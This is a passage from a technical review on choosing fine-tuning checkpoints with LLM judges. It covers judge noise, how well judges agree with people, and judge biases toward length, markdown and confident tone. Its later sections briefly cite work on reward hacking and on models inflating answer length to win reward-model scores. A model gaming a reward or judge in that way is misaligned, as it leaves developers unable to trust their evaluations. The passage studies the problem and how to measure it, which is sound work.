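- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 close pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. At a temperature of 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so some of this inconsistency may be position bias.

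The 2.24 points of noise in the worked example already include this randomness, because they cover every reason a verdict might be a win or a loss. But the judge's random errors on one checkpoint's answers are unrelated to its errors on another's, so they lower the correlation between checkpoints and make shared prompts less effective.

Repeating each call averages these errors out, but new prompts are usually a better use of the same number of calls. Suppose a fifth of the variance in verdicts comes from the judge's randomness and the rest from differences between prompts. With 500 calls, judging 500 prompts once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while judging 100 prompts five times each gives 4.6. Repeats make more sense when the developer has run out of prompts, but going from one call to five on the same 100 prompts only lowers the error from 5.0 to 4.6 points. Repeats help more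 when measuring the difference between checkpoints judged on the same prompts.

Repeated calls matter more when each verdict has to be right. Yagubyan found that matching the 50-call majority 95% of the time took a majority vote of 11 calls on average, and many more for the closest pairs. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had Qwen 3 judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, it was 79.4% accurate in a single run, 80.6% with a majority vote of three, and 79.2% with random sampling turned off.

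Turning off sampling can make a judge more consistent without making it more reliable. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge chooses answer A 60% of the time under one wording of its instructions and 40% of the time under another. At a temperature of 0, it may always choose A under the first wording and B under the second. Repeated calls with the same wording then agree, but the verdict depends entirely on which wording is used.

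Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* when they gave a Qwen judge 40 comparisons under 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006 on their scale, but increased variation between wordings from 0.011 to 0.054. More calls with one wording cannot reveal variation between wordings. Persistent errors like these also explain why, in Messing's (2026) *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and wording were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones.

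### What selection gains with real labels

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on maths and commonsense questions and scored every checkpoint against an answer key. Their study is a useful benchmark because any difficulty they had in finding the best checkpoint came from limited data and small differences between checkpoints, not from judge error.

Noise alone could produce much of the 3.5-point median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints. If ten equally good checkpoints each had 1 point of independent noise in their scores, the best and worst would differ by about 3.1 points on average.

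Chang and colleagues therefore separated three claims that developers often run together. One is that more validation data leads to a better choice. Another is that choosing by accuracy beats choosing by validation loss. The third is that it beats simply keeping the last checkpoint. They tested the claims on 60 maths runs, choosing checkpoints on validation questions and measuring the chosen ones on separate test questions. They then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, having fixed their methods in advance. The table gives the average change in test accuracy when they chose by validation accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets:

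| Comparison | Maths, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation set instead of 32 examples | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
| Instead of the lowest validation loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) |
| Instead of the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

The full set had 305 to 313 examples for maths and 1,024 for commonsense. The results support the first two claims and leave the third unresolved. In the maths runs, the lowest-loss checkpoint was 0.70 points worse than the last one, so choosing by accuracy instead of loss only recovered those points. A developer who compared the two selection rules only with each other would have reported a real improvement, but over a rule that did worse than using the last checkpoint.

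Checkpoints chosen by validation loss were only 0.05 points better with the full set than with 32 examples, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. More examples made the loss estimate more precise, but they didn't make loss a better measure of quality, just as they don't correct a biased judge.

An unresolved result leaves open whether selection helps. Choosing by accuracy did better on average than taking the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 maths configurations (combinations of model, task and training method) and worse in 10. In a further test with 1,024 distinct maths questions, the average gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34. Still, the original maths results make an average gain of much more than a third of a point unlikely in settings like these.

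The split-half test described earlier shows how easily a developer could miss this: the lead was 1.33 points on one half of the questions and 0.05 on the other. Chang and colleagues averaged those figures over 200 random divisions of each test set, choosing on each half in turn. The difference of about 1.3 points, which they call same-item optimism, comes from choosing and scoring on the same items. This is the same selection optimism as in the worked example, measured here on real checkpoints.

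The last checkpoint is hard to beat partly because it has had the most training and may already be better than average. In the worked example, selection with 500 separate prompts gained 0.6 points over the average checkpoint, so it would gain nothing over a last checkpoint that was already 0.6 points above average. These runs also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as training went on. This may have made the late checkpoints steadier.

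The last checkpoint could be a worse default in a run that overfits badly or damages another ability, as the long runs by O'Neill and colleagues damaged instruction-following. In ordinary fine-tuning runs, however, selecting with hundreds of correct answers did not establish an average gain over the last checkpoint, so a judge of the same outputs is unlikely to establish one with a few hundred prompts.

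### Signals that need no judge

Chang and colleagues also tested a rule that uses neither labels nor a judge. For each prompt, they found the answer that the run's checkpoints gave most often. A checkpoint's agreement score is the share of prompts on which it gives that answer, so matching on 270 of 300 prompts gives a score of 90%. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. The idea is that correct answers tend to coincide while mistakes vary.

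In the maths runs, agreement did about as well as the answer key. The checkpoints it selected were 0.85 points more accurate than those selected by loss. They were also 0.15 points more accurate than the last checkpoint, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.37, so that difference is again unresolved. The commonsense runs gave similar gains of 1.08 points over loss and 0.12 over the last checkpoint. In the further maths test with 1,024 questions, the advantage over loss was only 0.14 points, and the interval included zero. Same-item optimism was 0.31 points, much smaller than for accuracy, probably because selecting by agreement cannot favour a checkpoint for the questions it happened to get right.

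Agreement has two limitations for open-ended work. Checkpoints from one run learned from the same examples, so they may share mistakes, and the rule then favours the checkpoint that makes those mistakes most consistently. The rule also requires answers that can match exactly, but two good replies about a wool stain will almost never be identical, and deciding whether they give the same advice would again require a judge.

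*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring reinforcement learning checkpoints from the training log. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the log records the reward for each answer and the probability the model gave to each token. A checkpoint's score is based on the questions from the training steps just before it, usually the last 100. These questions are ranked by the model's uncertainty, where a lower average log-probability for the tokens in its own answers means more uncertainty. The score is the average reward on the most uncertain few percent. This requires almost no extra computation.

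They tested the method on three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, each trained separately on three sets of maths problems with three random seeds. Each run had ten checkpoints, and the chosen one was scored on four maths benchmarks. With three models and four benchmarks, there were 12 comparisons per training set. The method had the best result, including ties, in 6, 9 and 5 of these comparisons, while the best alternative on each training set had it in 4, 2 and 3. The alternatives included keeping the last checkpoint and choosing by reward on separate validation questions.

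These results are promising, but Nguyen and colleagues chose the percentage of questions to use by its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, so selection probably made the results somewhat optimistic. The scores also rest on few questions. With eight questions per step, a 100-step window contains 800, and the 3% they used for one model is 24. Different checkpoints are scored on mostly different questions, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. The method needs no new labels, but it still relied on existing ones in these runs, because the rewards measured whether the maths answers were correct. If a judge supplied the rewards, its mistakes would affect the choice of checkpoint.

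## How well judges agree with people

Developers who can't collect human verdicts on their own checkpoints usually rely on published evidence that judges agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known figure, that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat questions. This figure measures agreement on individual pairs of answers, but a developer choosing a checkpoint needs the judge's averages over hundreds of prompts to rank the checkpoints as people would.

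A claim that a judge "agrees with people" may mean that it gives a single answer the score people would give, that it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, or that it ranks whole models as people do. A judge can be much better at one of these than at another. Suppose people prefer model B's answers to model A's on 60% of prompts, and a judge matches their choice 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge will prefer B on

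0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts

Suppose people prefer checkpoint B to checkpoint A overall, and a judge disagrees with them on three comparisons in ten. If its errors favor neither checkpoint, it will still rank B first given enough prompts. If its errors all favor A, it will agree with people just as often but can rank A first.

### Scoring single answers

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 54 models score single answers. Three expert annotators scored each of 1,994 answers to questions about documents and other texts as wrong, partly right or right, and each judge then scored the same answers. For 36 of the 54 judges, the correlation with the annotators' average was at least 0.80. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, had the highest correlation, 0.88, slightly above several larger and newer models.

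A constant difference in strictness does not affect correlation. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. This difference matters for reporting a model's accuracy but not for ranking checkpoints, provided the judge is equally strict with all of them.

Han and colleagues wanted judges that could replace an annotator, so they also required a high kappa. The three annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80. The researchers added each judge to the group and checked whether its average kappa was within one standard deviation of theirs. Of the judges that had passed the correlation test, 23 were within this range and four were above it, which gives a top tier of 27. The four agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues note that this could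 mean these judges are more reliable or that they oversimplify difficult cases.

The number 27 depends on the cutoff. It would be 18 with a cutoff of 0.5 standard deviations and 29 with a cutoff of 1.5. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate, since three annotators form only three pairs.

More importantly, the annotators and judges all had a reference answer to compare with. The study therefore shows that many models can check an answer against a key about as well as a person can, but checking against a key is easier than rating career advice. Without a key, agreement varies greatly by task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), GPT-4o's average correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for recipes but only 0.26 and 0.22 for two sets of chatbot conversations.

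### Choosing between two answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers with expert human verdicts. The judges matched 79% to 85% of the verdicts, about the same as in 2023, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation for this gap, can't account for all of it. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, and 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. A more likely explanation is that the 79–85% figures leave out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. Judges often pick a winner when people call a tie. The commonly quoted 80% therefore describes agreement on pairs where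 people had a clear preference, and neighbouring checkpoints probably produce fewer such pairs.

The researchers also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench, without ties | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
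| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which answer people preferred. This may be partly because people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. A judge's accuracy on maths or coding is therefore weak evidence about how it will rate open-ended replies.

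*Reliability without Validity* also describes a judge that is stable but wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, but it favored one position about 69% of the time when shown each pair in both orders. Length seemed to matter much less. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, although Norman and colleagues tried only one set of instructions.

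### Choosing the best of several answers

A chat system can generate several replies to a prompt and show the user only the one a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines how well judges make this choice, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers: two from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores.

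The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average to remove the differences between prompts. To see why, suppose two answers to an easy prompt have reference scores of 90 and 92, and two answers to a hard prompt have 40 and 42. A judge that gives both easy answers 85 and both hard answers 45 has an almost perfect overall correlation, but its scores can't be used to pick the better answer to either prompt. In this data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

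He measured the practical value of the judge's choices by how much of the possible gain they captured:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices)

Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ties caused much of the shortfall, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt.

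When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, the share of ties across 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not show. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest.

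The size of this improvement may not carry over to other settings. The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raised overall recovery. In a smaller test, when the judge compared all six pairs among four answers instead of scoring each answer separately, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above the 21% in the main experiment, so recovery depends heavily on the set-up.

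Landesberg's figures may not measure agreement with people. His prompts and sets of answers appear to come from an earlier project that used GPT-5's scores as the reference (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*). If he reused those scores, the correlation of 0.47 compares two sets of scores from the same model. His distinction between variation across prompts and variation within a prompt would still apply to human ratings.

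### Why choosing answers differs from choosing models

Landesberg's result concerns choosing which answer to show for a single prompt, where every mistake means showing a worse answer. A developer choosing a checkpoint averages the judge's scores over many prompts, so random mistakes largely cancel out. A judge that often picks the wrong answer to a prompt can therefore still be good at choosing between checkpoints.

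In the earlier project, Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap judge, score the answers of five systems. On average, it put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5 did, and it identified GPT-5's top system 79.6% of the time. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included a system instructed to give bad answers, and one had no real difference to find because it compared a model with a copy of itself.

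Correlation within prompts is a more informative check on a judge than overall correlation, even when the goal is to rank checkpoints. Landesberg suggests that overall correlation can be suitable for ranking models, but it is too lenient a check when the checkpoints answer the same prompts. A hard prompt lowers every checkpoint's score, so recognizing that it is hard does not help the judge rank them. The judge has to detect differences between answers to the same prompt. A low correlation within prompts matters less, however, when the developer averages over many prompts.

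### Ranking whole models

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested judges directly on ranking models. They used answers from 63 systems to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, and 48 judge set-ups. Eight of these were reward models. The other 40 came from using ten general language models in four ways:

- giving each answer a number from 0 to 100;
- giving it a verbal rating from "very bad" to "very good";
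- answering whether it was a good response, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- comparing it with an anchor answer from an older GPT-4 model.

The researchers combined each set-up's scores into a ranking of systems and compared it with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Qwen2.5-72B with verbal ratings agreed best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about one pair of systems in twelve differently from people. GPT-4o with an anchor and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82. People voted on different prompts from the ones the judges saw, which may explain some of the disagreement.

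These are the best set-ups in a large study, and other judges may do much worse. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across five judges evaluating the same nine systems.

A judge's accuracy on individual answers was a poor guide to how well it ranked systems. Gera and colleagues found that judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, were not always better at ranking. They caution that the instructions differed slightly and that developers of reward models may have tuned their models for RewardBench. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, made a cleaner comparison by measuring both abilities with the same answers and human votes, and the order of the judges still changed substantially between the two measures. In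 *Judging the Judges* (2024), most judges ranked nine models fairly well, with correlations above 0.7, although none matched people on individual answers as well as people matched each other.

The judging format mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge. In *JuStRank*, numbers and verbal ratings worked better than comparison with an anchor, except for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that pairwise verdicts agree better with people. Part of the explanation may be that the anchor comparison used a five-level scale, with slight and strong preferences for either answer and a tie in the middle. Gao and colleagues tested that scale separately from a plain choice between two answers. These are the rank correlations with human votes, using Arena-Hard prompts and a fixed GPT-4 answer for the comparisons:

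| Judge | Average of separate scores | Plain choice between two answers | Five-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

All three formats worked well with GPT-4o, but the plain choice was clearly best with Llama. On another set of prompts, taking the same separate scores from Llama and counting which model scored higher on each prompt, instead of averaging, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.88. Gao and colleagues explain that smaller judges gave most answers very similar scores, so the averages barely separated the models.

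*JuStRank* also shows that a judge can pick the same winner as people but by a different margin. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated differences in this way tended to rank systems better, perhaps because clearer gaps are easier to detect. But a 90% win rate from a judge doesn't imply that nine in ten users will prefer the new model.

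A judge with a high tau can still rank one system far from where people rank it. Many judges ranked Athene-70B first, although people did not. People ranked one GPT-4 version 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

### From different models to neighbouring checkpoints

A ranking of 63 different models contains many easy pairs. Suppose 80% of the pairs are easy, and a judge gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the close pairs. Overall, it orders 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 ≈ 90% of pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.81. Among the close pairs alone, tau is only 0.2. Nearly all pairs of neighbouring checkpoints are close, so 0.2 is the relevant figure for choosing between them.

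Landesberg found the same effect when choosing answers. Including the deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing the good answers.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect on models and name fine-tuned checkpoints of the same base model as an important use case. They recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, leaving out pairs too close for the human votes to separate. As the gap in ratings shrank, agreement with people fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, for example, tau fell by 0.25 for pairs about 40 rating points apart. At that gap, the higher-rated model wins about 56% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints are often closer than that. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise reports that judges had limited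 ability to separate strong search systems with small but meaningful differences.

Some of this decline could be noise, which more prompts would reduce. The judge from the start of this section matches people 70% of the time and makes random errors. If people prefer checkpoint B on 51% of prompts, that judge will pick B on 50.4%. The developer would need about 62,500 prompts for that lead to equal two standard errors, compared with 10,000 for a judge that always matched people. Even an unbiased judge is therefore of little use for differences this small unless the developer has tens of thousands of prompts.

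Judges may also do better on checkpoints than on unrelated models that are equally close in quality. Two checkpoints from one run usually have a similar writing style, so a judge's bias toward, say, bullet points may raise both scores by about the same amount. This is less likely if the style changes a lot during training.

The direct test would be to have people and a judge both rank the checkpoints of one run. Such studies seem to be rare, and the closest evidence concerns individual answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a check on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model during reinforcement learning. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs, each with one answer from the model and one reference response, drawn from all the checkpoints:

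| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 78.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-nano and the first researcher | 75.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-nano and the second researcher | 75.0% | 0.45 |

The judge agreed with each researcher almost as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The overall win rates were also close, at 68.5% for the judge and 70.0% and 71.5% for the researchers. But these figures combine all the checkpoints, so the judge could have overrated some and underrated others. Even with only ten checkpoints, each would have about 20 pairs, giving its win rate a standard error of about 10 points.

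In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings, and one researcher's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the other two. The judge tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers trust it to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels. This is reasonable if the judge is equally lenient throughout training. However, the researchers chose responses with a wide range of judge scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among similar checkpoints.

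Other projects compare successive versions mainly with automated judges. *Llama 2* (2023) tracked its chat model's progress with Meta's own reward models and GPT-4, and later used human evaluators for the major versions. Those versions came from successive rounds of training, so they probably differed more than neighbouring checkpoints do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used GPT-4o to score 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, on the same 76 tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash as a second judge to check the results.

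Direct evidence is lacking, probably largely because human comparisons are expensive. A developer who could afford 10,000 of them for every close pair of checkpoints could use them to choose between the two, and would have little need for a judge.

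## Judge biases that differ between checkpoints

A judge's bias can reverse the order of two checkpoints only if it affects them differently. This can happen because training changes style as well as quality. Later checkpoints may write longer answers, use more bullet points or sound more like the model that wrote the training data, and many judges reward these traits.

### A formula for judge bias

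Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, treat every answer as either good or bad, and every verdict as a pass or a fail. Three numbers then describe how a judge treats a checkpoint:

- b, the true score, is the share of its answers that are good.
- p, the true-positive rate, is the share of its good answers that the judge passes.
- q, the true-negative rate, is the share of its bad answers that the judge fails.

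The judge's score counts the good answers it passes and the bad answers it wrongly passes:

judge score = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − q)

Subtracting the true score b gives the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. If the two are equal, they cancel and the bias is zero, however many mistakes the judge makes.

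Here is how a judge can choose the worse of two checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| True score (b) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| True-positive rate (p) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| True-negative rate (q) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Judge score | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Judge bias | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Agreement with the truth | 86% | 82% |

Checkpoint A is three points better than B, but the judge scores B four points higher, mainly because it passes 32% of B's bad answers and only 20% of A's. Perhaps B's mistakes are more fluent. The judge is right more than 80% of the time on each checkpoint, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would miss the problem.

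If the judge had the same error rates on B's answers as on A's, with p at 0.90 and q at 0.80, B would have scored 0.60 and lost. But a small difference in error rates is enough to remove A's lead. With p at 0.90 for both, the two checkpoints would tie if the judge passed 25% of B's bad answers instead of 20%.

### What high agreement guarantees

Suppose a judge is right about 85% of each checkpoint's answers. The bias is largest when its mistakes on the other 15% all go the same way. If 70% of checkpoint A's answers are good and the judge only makes mistakes by failing good answers, A scores 55%. If 45% of checkpoint B's answers are good and the judge only makes mistakes by passing bad answers, B scores 60%. The judge therefore ranks B above A, even though A's true score is 25 points higher.

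In general, Dorner and colleagues prove that with an agreement rate of r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement therefore guarantees the order of two checkpoints only if their true scores differ by more than

2 × (1 − r)

For 85% agreement, this is 30 points. The judge would need 99% agreement on every checkpoint to guarantee the correct order when the gap is just above 2 points.

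They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the key and counts as a mistake, so X scores 95 and Y scores 90.

This exact result requires yes-or-no questions and models that are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues also tested real models on four-option questions. They scored the ten best models on a public leaderboard against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the MMLU knowledge test. The resulting order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. A developer faces this risk when a checkpoint is more accurate than its judge. The risk is smaller when judging is easier than answering, since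 a judge may recognize a rude reply even if it could not write a much better one.

Most comparisons are far from the worst case because a judge's mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel. In the table's example, the judge was wrong on 14% of A's answers, but the bias was only 2 points. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so the judge's mistakes on them are likely to be similar. Gera and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward each system as the difference between the win rate the judge gave the system and the win rate people gave it. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system ranked the systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56), but the best judges still ordered about eleven in twelve pairs the same way people did.

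What matters for checkpoint selection is therefore how much a biased trait changes during training, as well as how much the judge likes it. For a trait such as bullet points, a rough estimate is

differential bias ≈ change in the share of answers with the trait × undeserved credit per answer

Even a weak bias can matter if the trait spreads quickly.

### Answer length

Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. If answers grew longer during training,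 the Llama judge would probably favor late checkpoints and the Claude judge might slightly favor early ones.

The judges did not simply reward length or brevity. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but their pairs also differed in content, so their result does not rule out judges favoring padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found verbosity bias in that year's judges.

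Researchers have measured changes in length during training directly. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the answers. They compared ordinary training with a version that reduced the reward for long answers. Arena-Hard's judge scores made no correction for length, while the AlpacaEval scores did:

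| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score, length-controlled | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B, ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B, long answers penalized | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B, ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
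| 8B, long answers penalized | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

After ordinary training, the 4B model scored higher on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval, so a developer's choice between the trained model and the original would depend on the benchmark. Length cannot explain the whole rise on Arena-Hard, because the model trained with the penalty gained just as much with answers only about 20% longer. We can't tell from the table which version users would prefer, because the benchmarks use different prompts and people did not rate the answers.

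The 8B model's answers grew steadily longer throughout ordinary training, so the drift affected intermediate checkpoints as well as the last one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers from a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, approached the maximum length the model could generate.

Answers can also get shorter during training, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports for the median answer from two models. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the same model's answers grew longer with one mix of training data and became much shorter with another. A developer should therefore measure the length of each checkpoint's answers, which takes almost no effort, before guessing which checkpoints a judge will favor.

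*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that as a small Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning, its wrong answers grew longer while its right answers stayed about the same length. A judge biased toward longer answers might then pass more of the wrong ones, which would lower q at later checkpoints, as in the worked example. This effect on the judge is inferred from the measured change in length.

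### Length-controlled win rates

The usual correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a model of the judge's verdicts with three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model term + length weight × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term reflects how good the checkpoint is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term reflects how hard each prompt is. The difference in length is d, and its standard deviation is s. The tanh function levels off, so once d is large, increasing it further has little effect.

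The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of a win when the length term is set to zero. For example, if the model and instruction terms are zero and the length term is 0.4, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.4), or about 60%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to 50%, so length accounted for the whole lead.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite significant at the 5% level.

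The remaining variation is large compared with the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful. The correction may therefore remove some of the credit later checkpoints deserve if their answers are longer because they are more complete.

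Very short, bad answers can also inflate the length-corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, because the correction attributed the failures to length. They lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% by penalizing large length weights. A checkpoint that often stops too early could benefit in the same way, so it is sensible to look at both win rates and the shortest answers.

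### Formatting and confident tone

Soumik found a larger bias toward formatting than toward length. The judges compared plain prose and markdown versions of the same content. On the same kind of scale, the bias toward markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

People may find formatted answers easier to read, in which case a judge should give them some credit. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points, but an error that size would not explain the highest judge figures.

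Suppose a judge favors headings and bullet points, so that using them raises an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points regardless of quality. If 20% of an early checkpoint's answers use them and 70% of a later one's do, the later checkpoint gains 0.5 × 8 = 4 points in win rate from formatting alone.

Such drift in formatting is inferred, but there is good evidence that models pick up the style of the answers they are fine-tuned on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned copies of a model on answers from three different models and trained a small classifier to tell the copies' answers apart. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This result does not show when in training the differences appear or whether they keep growing.

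A confident tone could cause the same problem, particularly when the answer is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test in which a model rewrites a wrong answer to sound like an expert who is certain, without changing the claim. A similar test gives a faulty maths solution a textbook layout without fixing its errors. If the judge passes more of the rewritten answers than of the originals, style alone has lowered its true-negative rate. A developer could run either test on wrong answers from an early and a late checkpoint. The idea that checkpoints usually become more confident during training is also an inference.

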